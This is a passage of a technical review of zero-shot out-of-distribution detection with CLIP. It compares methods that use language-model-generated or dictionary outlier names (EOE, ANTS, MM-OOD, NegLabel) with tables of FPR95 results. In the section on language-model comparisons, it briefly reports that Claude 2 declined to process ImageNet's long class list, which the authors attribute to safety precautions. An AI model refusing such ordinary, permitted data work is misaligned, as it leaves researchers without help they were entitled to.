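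However, the remark about the denominator doesn't hold for every list. With all 200 bird species as the known classes and the four far sets as outliers, the denominator alone cut the average FPR95 from 7.1% to 0.2%, leaving almost nothing for the penalty to improve.

The approximation above suggests why. A photograph of a bird matches all 200 bird names fairly well, so its best match doesn't stand out much from their average. Adding 500 names of other things lowers the average for the bird and tends to raise it for a landscape. The generated names can move the average a long way on the bird list, where they make up five sevenths of the names, but less far on ImageNet-1K, where they make up only a third.

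### How strong the penalty should be

The value of β matters much more than whether a penalty is used at all. The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, from Cao and colleagues' sweep over β and the number of generated names.

| Outliers | Generated names | MCM | β = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 per class | 11.2 | 10.3 | 8.4 | 11.5 | 21.8 | 47.0 |
| Near | 3 per class | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 16.6 | 31.3 |
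| Near | 10 per class | 11.2 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 11.7 | 24.5 |
| Fine-grained | 100 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 62.2 | 59.7 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Fine-grained | 500 | 68.7 | 65.4 | 60.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| Far, ImageNet-1K | 100 | 42.8 | 40.8 | 33.4 | 31.7 | 33.2 | 36.1 |
| Far, ImageNet-1K | 500 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 30.1 | 28.5 | 29.6 | 32.1 |

A β of 0.25 beats MCM in every row. But for near outliers with one generated name per class, raising β to 1 increases FPR95 from 8.4% to 47.0%, about four times MCM's figure.

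The likely reason is that the penalty also lowers the scores of known pictures. A real horse has some similarity to "zebra" and "deer", so a large β lowers its score considerably. The penalty helps only if the outliers' scores fall even more, which requires the list to contain names close to them. With ten known classes and ten generated names, many outliers will have no close match. Going from one to ten names per class cuts the damage at β = 1 by about half, which is consistent with the extra names covering more of the outliers.

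The four far sets for ImageNet-1K support this explanation. With 500 generated names, raising β from 0 to 0.75 cut FPR95 on the plants of iNaturalist from 24.3% to 7.1%, but raised it on Textures from 55.9% to 68.2%. The list has many names for flowers and meadows but very few for patterns, so the benefit of a strong penalty depends on how well the generated names match the actual outliers.

A larger β works better for fine-grained outliers, with the best average at 0.75. This is probably because a language model can list many birds or dog breeds, and the outliers are likely to resemble some of them. But the best β still varies by dataset. On pets, FPR95 keeps falling as β increases, from 52.6% at β = 0.25 to 36.6% at β = 1. On food, it is lowest at β = 0.5, and at β = 1 it is 45.4%, slightly worse than MCM's 43.4%.

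Someone deploying a system has no outliers to tune β on, so the best value for each collection is of limited use. Cao and colleagues recommend a value between 0.25 and 0.5, and use 0.25 throughout their main results. On the test sets, 0.25 isn't the best value for fine-grained outliers or for ImageNet-1K, so at least those results don't seem to benefit from tuning β on the outliers.

### How many names are enough

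More names help somewhat, but most of the gain comes from the first names added. On ImageNet-1K with β at 0.25, the first 100 names cut FPR95 from 42.8% to 33.4%. Going to 300 names changed it by less than half a point, and 500 names brought it to 30.1%.

Going from 100 to 300 names has little effect because the longer list repeats many names. In the 300-name list that Cao and colleagues print, a run of about fifty names, from "lavender field" to "desert oasis with camels", recurs word for word, and several other names appear more than once. GPT-3.5 had apparently run out of new names. A repeated name can change the largest generated share only by splitting the total slightly differently, so it adds almost no information.

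Most of the improvement from 300 to 500 names came on iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 20.2% to 12.3%. On the other three sets it changed by about two points or less. A few apt names, perhaps of plants, seem to have helped more than the larger number did. Prompts that asked for unrelated or dissimilar classes also gave somewhat worse results than the one that asked for look-alikes, which again suggests that the choice of names has some effect apart from their number.

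For near outliers, the best number of names per class depends on the penalty. At β = 0.25, one name does slightly better than ten (8.4% against 9.9%), but at β = 0.5, ten do better (8.8% against 11.5%). These differences are small enough that the particular names GPT-3.5 happened to write could account for some of them.

### Whether a better language model writes better names

One might expect the method to improve steadily with the language model, since everything depends on its guesses. The effect so far is modest. On the same three hard pairs as before, Cao and colleagues compared lists by five models of 2023 and 2024:

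| Source of names | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 60.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 55.1 | 85.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 54.7 | 84.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 54.2 | 85.0 |

Every model beat MCM, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about two points. But Mixtral, an open model, came within half a point of GPT-4 and beat it on food. In a separate test with ImageNet-10 as the known list, even the small LLaMA2-7B had a lower FPR95 than GPT-3.5. The weaker models had practical problems. LLaMA2-7B did not follow the required output format, and Claude 2 declined to process a list as long as ImageNet's, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its safety precautions.

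Xu and colleagues got less favourable results when they reran EOE using the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA to generate the names. They used the bird, car, food and pet collections as known classes and tested against the four far sets. With 12 names per known class, EOE's average FPR95 was 1.65%, much better than MCM's 5.84%. But a threshold on the best raw similarity, which needs no softmax or generated names, reached 1.59%. In the original paper, which used GPT-3.5's names, EOE clearly beat this baseline, with 0.21% against 0.69%. LLaVA's names may be worse, or the two set-ups may differ in some other way, since MCM's average is more than twice as high in the rerun.

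Xu and colleagues also tried showing LLaVA images of the known classes while it generated outlier names. The results for far outliers were disappointing because the names stayed too close to the images. Their revised method leaves those images out. GPT-4 supplies initial labels for broad groups, LLaVA proposes a class unlike them, an image generator draws that class, and LLaVA produces the final name from the drawing. With the same number of names as EOE, this lowered average FPR95 from 1.65% to 1.43%. The improvement is small given the added steps, although there was little left to gain on these datasets.

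### Newer models and a filter for appearance

Evidence on the models of 2025 and 2026 comes from a related task, object detection, in which a system draws a box around each object and names it. *NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) uses generated names to reject boxes whose contents belong to no known class. Its main experiments use YOLO-World, a detector that compares regions of an image with class names, much as CLIP does with whole images.

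EOE leaves it to the language model to judge what looks alike. Zhang and colleagues check this with CLIP:

1. A language model writes a pool of candidates, more than 200 for the 20 known classes of the PASCAL VOC collection.
2. CLIP compares each candidate with the average image vector of each known class, and the filter keeps candidates with a similarity above 0.5.
3. Of these, the method keeps the 20 whose text vectors are least similar to any known name. This removes candidates such as "school bus" and "sofa", which come too close to classes on the list.

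The remaining names should refer to things that look like the known classes but mean something different. The threshold of 0.5 is puzzling because raw CLIP similarities are around 0.3 even for a good match, so the filter presumably uses some other scale. NegAS is not zero-shot in EOE's sense, because it needs pictures of the known classes both for the filter and to train its prompts. Its score is the detector's highest confidence in a known name minus its highest confidence in a generated one, which resembles EOE's score with β set to 1.

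With VOC as the known list and outliers from COCO, the choice of language model made little difference. FPR95 was 9.9% with the open model Qwen3, 10.4% with GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4, 10.9% with GPT-5 and 11.0% with Opus 4.5. Repeated runs with a single model varied by about 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the ranking means little. The same detector with trained prompts but no generated names had an FPR95 of 13.9%. All the lists went through the same filter, which may have evened out their differences. So a stronger model could matter more for a method like EOE that uses nearly everything the model writes.

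The number of names had a stranger effect on outliers from OpenImages, a larger and more varied collection, where FPR95 was 40.6% with 10 generated names, 23.3% with 20 and 38.2% with 30. The sharp dip at 20 is hard to explain by anything general about generated names, and the headline result depends on it. The comparison with dictionary words on the same outliers is more convincing, because generated names did better at every number tried, usually by three to five points. On COCO, the two sources performed about equally, except that generated names did better with 20 names and worse with 30.

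Zhang and colleagues also measured how well their list covered the outliers. On average, the closest generated name had a text similarity of 0.65 to a COCO outlier class but only 0.40 to an OpenImages one. They then added slight random noise to the vectors of the generated names during training, so that each name also covered similar meanings. This cut FPR95 on OpenImages from 33.4% to 23.3% and left it unchanged on COCO, where the names were already close. As in EOE's β sweep, the results seem to depend on whether the list contains names close to the outliers that appear.

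### Imagined classes as training material

In *On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection*, published a year before EOE, Park and colleagues (2023) replaced the sample images in outlier exposure with text. CLIP places text and images in a shared space, so a sentence about a zebra can stand in for a photograph of one. The team tried single words, descriptions and full captions, written by language models or captioners, and reports competitive results on large-scale and hard benchmarks. They found that results with real outlier images varied a lot with the choice of collection, and that preparing the images took considerable time. Text avoids both problems, but unlike EOE, their method still has to train on the known classes.

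ODPC, a 2024 method, uses a language model to generate "peer classes" of the known ones, such as wolf for dog. It uses them in a training loss that draws each known class into a tighter cluster and sharpens the boundaries between classes. The peer classes are much like the answers to EOE's near prompt, but they shape the image representation rather than only competing with the known names at test time.

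A language model can also describe the boundaries between known classes without naming any outlier. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask a language model what distinguishes a tiger from a wolf, bear, leopard or lion. They turn the answer, "striped fur", into a positive prompt, "a photo of a tiger, which has striped fur", and a negative one, "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur". CLIP's text encoder may not properly convey the meaning of "no", so they train an extra layer on labelled pictures to adjust the prompts. A graph network then passes the information to the image side.

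With CIFAR-100 as the known list, He and colleagues report AUROC gains of 1.1 to 4.4 points over the best earlier method on four outlier sets. Their method also uses extra training and a graph network, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the language model's descriptions.

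## The case for showing the generator suspected outliers

When GPT-3.5 generated outlier names for ImageNet-1K, most of them described scenery, and pictures of surfaces and patterns were wrongly accepted almost as often as they were without any list. A better prompt might improve EOE's names, but a system in use also receives a stream of pictures, some of them outliers. A multimodal model could look at these pictures instead of guessing.

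*ANTS* (September 2025, later published at CVPR 2026) argues that earlier methods choose names without any understanding of the outlier images, so the names tend to lie too far from the outliers that arrive. Unlike ZOC, ANTS describes only images that already look like outliers, and it keeps the descriptions as rival names for later images.

### How ANTS builds its two lists

ANTS leaves CLIP unchanged and needs no labelled images. As pictures arrive in batches, it works as follows:

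1. A first detector scores the pictures, and those with low scores become suspects. By default this detector is Jiang and colleagues' score with 10,000 dictionary words as rivals. The cut-off starts at 0.9 and then adapts to the stream.
2. A multimodal model, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, describes each suspect in under eight words. The prompt forbids the name of the known class that CLIP predicted.
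3. ANTS finds the known classes that past pictures most often resemble and keeps 8% of the list, or 80 of ImageNet's thousand. LLaVA names five look-alikes for each, which makes at most 400 names.
4. CLIP scores each picture twice, with the descriptions as rivals and then with the look-alikes. The final score is a weighted average of the two.

Both lists start out with the dictionary words, so the system has rivals to use before it has seen a single outlier.

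The descriptions are meant for far outliers. The paper's supplement includes an iceberg photograph from the SUN collection as an example. The highest-scoring known name, "polar bear", gets a share of 0.0001, while "Icebergs floating in the water" gets 0.08 and several other iceberg sentences get similar shares. No single sentence needs a large share, because together they leave almost none for the known names.

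The look-alike names are meant for near outliers. For a food picture that fits "burrito" better than any other known name, the generated name "quesadilla" gets 0.947 of the total and "burrito" gets 0.0012.

The look-alike step uses the test images only to choose which classes to ask the model about. The model's task is then much like the one in EOE's near prompt, applied to 80 classes instead of a thousand. Only the descriptions depend on showing a model a suspected outlier.

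### How ANTS weighs the two scores

A short description is too coarse for near outliers, because "a brown animal in a field" fits a zebra-like outlier and a real horse about equally well. Look-alike names are close to the known classes, so they may match a far outlier only weakly and a known image too strongly. The best mix of the two therefore depends on which kind of outlier appears, and ANTS estimates this from the suspected outliers.

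Let a be the suspects' average score against the descriptions, and b their average score against the look-alikes. The weight is

λ = (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b))

and the final score is λ times the description score plus (1 − λ) times the look-alike score.

In an invented example, the suspects' scores average 0.10 against the descriptions and 0.40 against the look-alikes. The descriptions lower the scores more, which suggests far outliers, and λ = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.60. If the averages were swapped, λ would be 0.40 and the look-alikes would count for more.

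According to the paper's explanation, λ approaches 1 when the suspects score higher against the descriptions, but the formula gives a smaller λ in that case. The formula is almost certainly the intended version, because the reasoning about far and near outliers depends on it.

If both averages are below 0.5, the weight λ stays between one third and two thirds, so ANTS never switches either list off entirely. This is probably sensible when a stream contains both kinds of outlier.

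### What each part contributes

ANTS tested its parts separately, with ImageNet-1K as the list of known classes. The near outliers come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far ones from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The figures are FPR95 in percent.

| Rival names | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary words only | 68.2 | 27.3 |
| Descriptions, images not selected | 74.5 | 43.9 |
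| Descriptions of suspects | 73.7 | 19.2 |
| Look-alikes, classes not selected | 74.4 | 53.8 |
| Look-alikes of selected classes | 63.1 | 23.4 |
| Both lists, equal weight | 62.1 | 21.7 |
| Both lists, adaptive weight | 61.0 | 15.4 |

Descriptions of unselected pictures do much worse than dictionary words. This looks like the problem with captioning on ImageNet, where descriptions of known-class pictures competed with the known names. Describing only suspected outliers cuts FPR95 on far outliers from 43.9% to 19.2%, which is by far the clearest evidence for the method's central idea.

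The same restriction hardly helps with near outliers. Descriptions of suspected outliers still do over five points worse there than the dictionary words they are meant to improve on. The gain on near outliers comes from the look-alikes, and only if ANTS selects the classes first. Adding descriptions and the adaptive weight to those look-alikes lowers FPR95 by only about two more points. The case for showing the model suspected outliers is therefore strong for far outliers but fairly weak for near ones.

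The adaptive weight appears to improve results by 6.3 points on far outliers and one point on near ones, compared with equal weights. The far result is a bit surprising given how gently λ changes. Another comparison in the supplement, apparently on a different selection of outliers, shows a smaller effect. On far outliers, the adaptive score has an FPR95 of 20.0%, against 21.7% for descriptions alone and 31.2% for look-alikes alone. On near outliers its FPR95 is 59.2%, about three points lower than for look-alikes alone. Logarithmic and exponential versions of the weight did slightly worse than the simple fraction.

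The team also varied the model and the prompts. Multimodal models of all sizes did about equally well on far outliers, and larger ones did better on near outliers, with LLaVA-7B best overall. This may be because describing an iceberg is easy, while thinking of a good look-alike for a burrito takes more knowledge. Limiting descriptions to fewer than three words and asking for classes unlike the common known ones each made rejection worse. Longer descriptions helped up to an average length of 8.4, after which extra words diluted them. If that length is in words, LLaVA does not strictly follow its length limit.

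### MM-OOD shows the model other pictures

Xu and colleagues agree that the name generator should see pictures, but their method, MM-OOD, never shows it a test image. The pictures come from the known classes or from an image generator, depending on the kind of outlier the user expects.

For near outliers, MM-OOD averages the CLIP vectors of all available pictures of a known class and picks the picture closest to the average. LLaVA receives this picture along with the class name and suggests classes that look similar but belong to other domains. The prompt closely follows EOE's near prompt, including a worked example in which a husky resembles a grey wolf, a black stone and a red panda. EOE's prompt has no picture, so its model has to rely on what it learned in training about how the class looks. MM-OOD needs labelled pictures of every known class for this branch, which therefore isn't zero-shot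 in EOE's sense.

For far outliers, MM-OOD uses LLaVA to propose a remote class, Stable Diffusion v1.5 to generate an image of it, and LLaVA again to produce the final names from that image. Xu and colleagues regard this as a form of step-by-step reasoning.

A drawing of an imagined class can't contain any information about the outliers that will actually arrive. If the first guess is a waterfall and the stream contains fabrics, the drawing will show a waterfall. But the drawing can change what the model suggests next. According to Xu and colleagues, LLaVA tends to suggest things similar to whatever picture it sees, so a picture from far outside the known classes leads it to suggest things further from those classes. MM-OOD is therefore evidence that pictures help a model come up with unseen classes, but it provides little evidence about whether suspected outliers are the right pictures to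 use.

The comparison with EOE is fairly well controlled, because MM-OOD keeps EOE's score and its penalty of β = 0.25 and changes only how the names are generated. On the two small ImageNet subsets, showing LLaVA a picture of a known class lowered average FPR95 from 6.7% to 4.5%. With food as the known list and six generated names per class, FPR95 on far outliers was 1.8% for MM-OOD and 2.4% for EOE. Tripling the penalty raised it to 3.2% for MM-OOD and 6.5% for EOE. A stronger penalty does more harm when names are badly placed, so MM-OOD's smaller increase suggests that its names are better.

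Other tests are less encouraging. Using the bird collection as the known list, Xu and colleagues compared MM-OOD's names for far outliers with random words from WordNet. Average FPR95 was 3.9% with MM-OOD's names and 4.3% with random words. In their main comparison on the same birds, EOE's names, generated without any picture, reached 3.8%. On ImageNet-1K, MM-OOD improved on their rerun of EOE by less than a point, and both had an FPR95 near 60%, well above the 43% that MCM usually gets without generated names.

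The choice of multimodal model mattered more than the drawings. With food as the known list, FPR95 averaged 1.65% for EOE and 1.10% for MM-OOD when LLaVA generated the names. With Qwen2-VL, a newer model, it was 3.55% and 2.90%. MM-OOD with Qwen2-VL did worse than plain EOE with LLaVA, and hardly better than MCM's 2.95%. Neither model is recent as of late 2026, and the comparison gives no reason to assume that a newer one will generate more useful names.

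Adding a drawing to the prompt also solved a practical problem with InternVL2.5, another multimodal model. Given EOE's text-only prompts, it sometimes responded that it couldn't understand the image, although there was none. With a drawing, it produced usable names.

Like EOE, MM-OOD requires the user to know in advance whether outliers will be near or far. Xu and colleagues suggest generating half the names with each branch if the user doesn't know, but give no results for this mixture. ANTS handles the problem better because its weight adjusts to the incoming images.

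### When outliers are rare

ANTS can only learn from outliers that the first detector flags. The detector also flags some known-class pictures by mistake, and the effect of these mistakes depends on how common outliers are.

Suppose a first detector accepts 95% of known pictures and rejects 75% of outliers, roughly what Jiang and colleagues' method achieves on the four far sets. In a stream of 10,000 pictures, half of them outliers, it flags 3,750 outliers and 250 known pictures, so only 6% of the suspects are known pictures. If 1% of the stream are outliers, it flags 75 outliers and 495 known pictures. Known pictures then make up 87% of the suspects, so most of the pictures the model describes are ones the system should accept.

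None of the experiments varies the share of outliers in the stream directly, but the team did add known-class pictures to the suspects on purpose. With far outliers, AUROC fell as follows:

| Known pictures among suspects | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96.1 |
| 30% | 95.9 |
| 50% | 95.8 |
| 70% | 94.1 |
| 90% | 93.6 |

The team concludes that ANTS is robust as long as fewer than half of the suspects are mistakes, and even when 90% are, its performance doesn't collapse. Still, the 1% stream falls at the bottom of this table. FPR95 might also have shown more damage than AUROC, because the known images that fit the list worst are the most likely to match a stray description of a known class.

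The ban on the predicted class name offers some protection. If the detector wrongly flags a horse that CLIP labels "horse", LLaVA has to describe it in other words, and that description should compete less strongly with "horse". But a picture of a known class often becomes a suspect because CLIP has misclassified it. If CLIP labels the horse "cat", the prompt bans only "cat", and LLaVA can still write "a brown horse in a field". That description could then compete with "horse" for every later picture of a horse. The experiments don't show how often this happens.

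*TTL* (Ye, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a further danger for systems that learn during testing. Pictures of known classes among the suspects pull the learned outlier text towards those classes, and the effect grows from batch to batch. ANTS should be less exposed to this growth, because its first detector keeps scoring with the dictionary words while the descriptions change. Bad descriptions can accumulate, but they don't influence which pictures become suspects next.

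The quality of the first detector seems to matter less than one might expect. ANTS still outperformed the previous best method when its first detector was replaced with MCM, which uses no rival names, or with a simpler filter based on distance from the known names. The tests used Textures for far outliers and NINCO for near ones.

### When the stream changes

How ANTS classifies an image depends on the images it has already processed. It compares the first iceberg in a stream only with dictionary words, but by the hundredth it has a collection of iceberg sentences to compare against. This works well on the usual test sets because their categories recur often, as in SUN, which has only 50. ANTS would benefit much less on a stream in which every outlier is one of a kind.

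To test for changes over time, the ANTS paper ran the method on all the near outliers from NINCO and then on the far ones from Textures, carrying the lists over from one to the other. ANTS performed well in this order and in reverse. These results suggest that it can handle a single shift between near and far outliers, but they don't cover a stream that keeps moving on to new subjects, or one in which outliers disappear for a long time and then return.

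Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, note that descriptions learned from early outliers may become less relevant as the stream changes. They also warn about the number of rival names. Each name added during testing enlarges the denominator, which lowers the scores of known pictures even if the name fits them poorly. In the earlier horse example, increasing the number of weak names from 500 to 10,000 would reduce the real horse's share from 0.992 to 0.86. A threshold chosen at the start of testing would therefore reject more horses as names were added.

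ANTS limits this by scoring its rivals in groups of 100 and by asking about only 8% of the known classes. Yang and colleagues go further by averaging the weights within each group instead of summing them, so the list's length has little effect on the score.

### What it costs to run

The ANTS team reports a speed of 356 pictures per second on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 384 for Jiang and colleagues' method, 392 for EOE and 186 for ZOC. ANTS uses a multimodal model but is only about 7% slower than Jiang and colleagues' method. The team attributes this to using a small model and describing a limited number of pictures, and names the extra graphics memory as a minor limitation.

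The difference between 384 and 356 pictures per second is only about 0.2 milliseconds per picture, which is hard to take at face value. If LLaVA needs one second per reply, this leaves time for one reply per 4,900 pictures. Asking about 80 known classes one at a time would take all the extra time available for some 390,000 pictures. Batching requests would reduce this time, but it seems likely that either LLaVA describes very few pictures or the reported speed excludes some of its work.

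Papers also report different speeds for the same method. The ANTS team measured 370 pictures per second for AdaNeg, an earlier method that stores the vectors of suspected outliers. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an average of 0.0058 seconds per picture for AdaNeg on the same type of card, or about 170 pictures per second.

MM-OOD's computation is easier to account for because it generates all its names before testing starts. Xu and colleagues measured about 125 minutes for a complete run on the food dataset with an A100 GPU, compared with 120 for EOE. Once the names are ready, classifying an image should take the same time with either method.

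### Learning from suspects without a multimodal model

ANTS learns from suspected outliers and describes what they show in words. Several 2026 methods also learn from suspected outliers, but without describing them.

Ye and colleagues give each known class a second prompt that represents outliers. They keep the class name and adjust the vectors for "a photo of a" until the prompt matches the suspected outliers. To limit mistakes, they split the suspects by confidence and push the prompts away from the doubtful ones. Yang and colleagues instead invent a word for each suspect. They adjust its vector until "a photo of" followed by that word matches the picture, and penalise any result that comes close to the known classes. The penalty requires sample pictures of each known class, which ANTS does not need.

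With ImageNet-1K as the known list, the reported average FPR95s of these methods on the four far sets are 12.5% and 6.7%, compared with 11.2% for ANTS. The inputs differ too much to rank the methods, but the results suggest that a good part of ANTS's gain on far outliers comes simply from having access to the suspected outliers. Measuring what LLaVA's sentences add would require giving both kinds of method the same suspected outliers and the same scoring rule.

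*Sparse MLLM Anchors, Dense Adaptation (2026)* also uses a multimodal model, but in a smaller role, for the related task of adapting an ordinary classifier to changing test pictures. The model describes only a few selected pictures. Its descriptions guide the adaptation but are not used as candidate class names, so a wrong description can't directly displace a picture's correct class.

Sentences still have one advantage over learned vectors, because people can read them. Someone who finds "a brown horse in a field" among the outlier descriptions can delete it, but they couldn't tell that a vector was misplaced by looking at its 512 numbers.

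## The case that generated names are unnecessary

ZOC, EOE and ANTS all need a second model to write outlier names. Sceptics think a simpler system would do as well. Ming and colleagues argue that the known names are enough if the system scores them properly. Jiang and colleagues accept that extra names help, but take them from a dictionary, so they don't need a language model to write them.

### A better captioner against MCM

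Ming and colleagues object that nobody can anticipate which outliers will appear, and that a captioner may name a known class. In 2022 they tested their method, MCM, against a version of ZOC with better components. Its captioner was ClipCap, which passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to the language model GPT-2. ClipCap was trained on Conceptual Captions, a much larger collection than COCO. The text-analysis toolkit spaCy extracted the nouns from each caption, and a filter removed any noun that exactly matched a known name.

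The filter removes caption words that duplicate known names. In the paper's example, "bird" is on the known list, and a caption of a bird in a tree supplies "bird" and "tree". The filter removes the second "bird", which would otherwise take about half of the total, so only "tree" competes with the known names. A caption of a man in a desert supplies "man" and "desert", which together take almost all of the total. In a test with ImageNet-10 as the known list and iNaturalist as outliers, the filter removed much of the overlap between the scores of known and outlier images.

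With ImageNet-20 as the known list, MCM beat the rebuilt captioner on all four far sets. The paper shows this comparison in a chart, and its tables list MCM's FPR95 as 1.0% on iNaturalist, 2.6% on SUN, 4.4% on Places and 2.4% on Textures. MCM made so few errors that the captioner's names could raise the error rate much more than they could lower it.

The filter also works better on the example than on the test. Eleven of the twenty names in ImageNet-20 have two words, such as "Arctic fox" and "timber wolf". A captioner will probably write "fox" or "wolf", which the filter keeps as rivals because they don't exactly match the listed names. The pipeline also uses the nouns of only one caption, without the 35 alternatives per position that give ZOC its variety. So the result is good evidence against captions with a crude filter, but weaker evidence against generated names in general.

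### How far a better score can go

EOE's own results give the sceptics stronger support. Cao and colleagues' baselines included MaxLogit, which simply thresholds an image's highest raw similarity to a known name. The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, on the four far sets.

| Known list | MCM | MaxLogit | EOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 birds | 7.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 196 cars | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
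| 101 foods | 1.86 | 2.37 | 0.65 |
| 37 pets | 1.69 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Average of these four | 2.68 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-1K | 42.77 | 69.08 | 30.09 |

On the four small lists, EOE cuts the average error by 2.47 points. Changing the score without adding any names cuts it by 1.99 points. Comparing EOE only with MCM would therefore credit the language model with the whole improvement, when most of it is possible without generated names.

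Nearly all of MaxLogit's gain comes from the birds, with a little from the pets. A landscape doesn't look like any bird, so its raw similarity to all 200 names is low and a threshold rejects it. MCM does worse because even a real bird resembles many of the 200 names. On food, MaxLogit does slightly better than MCM on three of the outlier sets but about twice as badly on Textures (8.3% against 4.0%), which raises its average.

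MaxLogit's advantage disappears when the known names are varied, even if there are few of them. Ming and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 2.2% for the raw similarity and 0.3% for MCM on ImageNet-10, and 13.9% and 2.6% on ImageNet-20. In a varied list, some name probably comes fairly close to almost any picture, so a high raw similarity is weaker evidence that the picture belongs to a known class. A user could choose between the two scores simply by checking whether the names belong to one family.

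No such choice makes the known names work well on ImageNet-1K, where MaxLogit accepts more than two thirds of the outliers. Ming and colleagues also tried three other scores there, and FPR95 was 78.1% for the variance of the similarities, 89.2% for the best name's lead over the second best, and 92.4% for the entropy of the softmax shares, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. In Cao and colleagues' tests, a larger CLIP model lowered MCM's FPR95 to 38.1%, which is still eight points above EOE's with the smaller model.

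A more serious rival is CLIPN, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a second text encoder, trained on a large caption collection to represent "no", so the system can compare a picture with both "a horse" and "no horse". CLIPN uses only the known names, and Cao and colleagues measured its FPR95 on ImageNet-1K at 30.4%, close to EOE's 30.1%. With the larger CLIP model, EOE did better, at 28.4% against 32.4%. CLIPN shows that extra names aren't the only way to improve on MCM for a long list, although it requires training the second encoder once.

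Extra names help more clearly when the known pictures look unusual. When the known pictures are ImageNet-Sketch's black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes, FPR95 rises to 70.1% for MCM and 76.1% for MaxLogit, while EOE's is 42.9%. Jiang and colleagues' dictionary method reaches 27.4% on the same test. They explain that MCM needs CLIP to single out one known name, which is harder with a rough drawing, whereas their score treats the known names as a group.

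### Choosing names from a dictionary

The dictionary method, NegLabel, starts with the tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives in WordNet and keeps the 10,000 that are farthest from the known names. It measures closeness by comparing the vectors that CLIP's text encoder produces for each word and each known name. For each word, it skips the nearest 5% of known names, so with a thousand names it uses roughly the fiftieth nearest. This stops one odd known name from distorting the measurement. If the known names are horse, cat and lorry, the rule would drop "pony" and keep a word like "isthmus".

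Jiang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain how a word as unrelated as "isthmus" could help to reject a picture of a zebra. In the model, each word either matches a picture or doesn't. If every word is slightly more likely to match an outlier than a known picture, the number of matches separates the two groups better as the list grows, even if no word describes the outlier well. Suppose the chance of a match is 2% for outliers and 1% for known pictures. With 500 words, a threshold that accepts 95% of known pictures also accepts about a third of outliers. That share falls to 14% with 1,000 words and 2% with 2,000.

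The model assumes that words are independent, but real words aren't, so the error never gets that low in practice. The basic idea can still work well. One test score ignored the known names and counted only the dictionary words with a similarity of at least 0.25 to the picture. Its FPR95 was 3.5% on iNaturalist but 89.4% on Places.

Jiang and colleagues also compared their selected words with random words from WordNet, using ImageNet-1K as the known list. The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, on the four far sets.

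| Number of words | Farthest from the known names | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.2 | 45.0 |
| 200 | 46.2 | 41.0 |
| 1,000 | 36.1 | 35.7 |
| 2,000 | 30.4 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 25.4 | 34.7 |
| 50,000 | 31.7 | 34.0 |

Using only the 100 farthest words hurts rejection, apparently because they are far from everything, including the outliers. The selection rule starts to help only with a couple of thousand words. Beyond 10,000, the results get worse again as the list includes words closer to the known names.

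The random column provides a baseline of random words, which EOE's experiments lack. A thousand random words lower FPR95 to 35.7%, about eight points below MCM, so much of the gain from any long list may come from its length. EOE reaches 30.1% with 500 generated names, whereas 500 random words should give an FPR95 between 36% and 41%. The generated names therefore seem to work better than random ones, though the two systems also use different scores and prompts.

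### NegLabel against EOE

In the published ImageNet-1K results, names taken from a dictionary do better than generated ones. The figures are again FPR95 in percent. Those for EOE and MCM come from Cao and colleagues, and those for NegLabel come from its own paper.

| Outliers | MCM | EOE | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.9 | 12.3 | 1.9 |
| SUN | 37.6 | 20.4 | 20.5 |
| Places | 44.7 | 30.2 | 35.6 |
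| Textures | 57.9 | 57.5 | 43.6 |
| Average | 42.8 | 30.1 | 25.4 |

Average AUROC is 94.2% for NegLabel and 93.0% for EOE. NegLabel is clearly better on plants and textures, while EOE is better on Places. This pattern makes sense because GPT-3.5's list for ImageNet was mostly scenery. On the small lists of birds, cars, foods and pets, the two methods are practically tied, with averages of 0.15% for NegLabel and 0.21% for EOE.

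However, NegLabel's lead on ImageNet-1K depends on the prompt wording around each name. EOE uses the usual "a photo of a …", while NegLabel uses "The nice …". Jiang and colleagues compared eight such prompts on the same four outlier sets, and their default did best. With "A photo of a …", NegLabel's FPR95 rises from 25.4% to 36.8%, above EOE's 30.1%. Most of the increase comes from Textures, where the rate rises from 43.6% to 72.1%. EOE might also improve with a better prompt, so this doesn't settle which method is stronger, but it makes the five-point lead hard to attribute to the dictionary.

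The choice of dictionary matters at least as much. With words from another English word list, FPR95 was 30.6%. With the titles of English Wikipedia articles it was 47.8%, and with French ones 54.7%, both worse than using no extra names. Jiang and colleagues describe the method as robust across sources and languages, which seems overstated. WordNet may work especially well here because ImageNet's classes are WordNet entries.

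A large dictionary may also contain the true names of the test outliers. Jiang and colleagues consider this fair if the dictionary is large enough, just as people accept zero-shot tests of CLIP even though it may have seen similar pictures in training. That is reasonable for everyday objects, but a product launched last month won't be in WordNet, and the benchmark can't measure how much worse the method would do on such a product.

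### Cleaning up lists from the internet

Ding and Pang (2024), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*, are stricter about overlapping names. They take 11,508 nouns from a public online list and remove every name that overlaps with a known class or with a class in any of the outlier sets. They then add the remaining names to CLIPN, the system with the "no" encoder.

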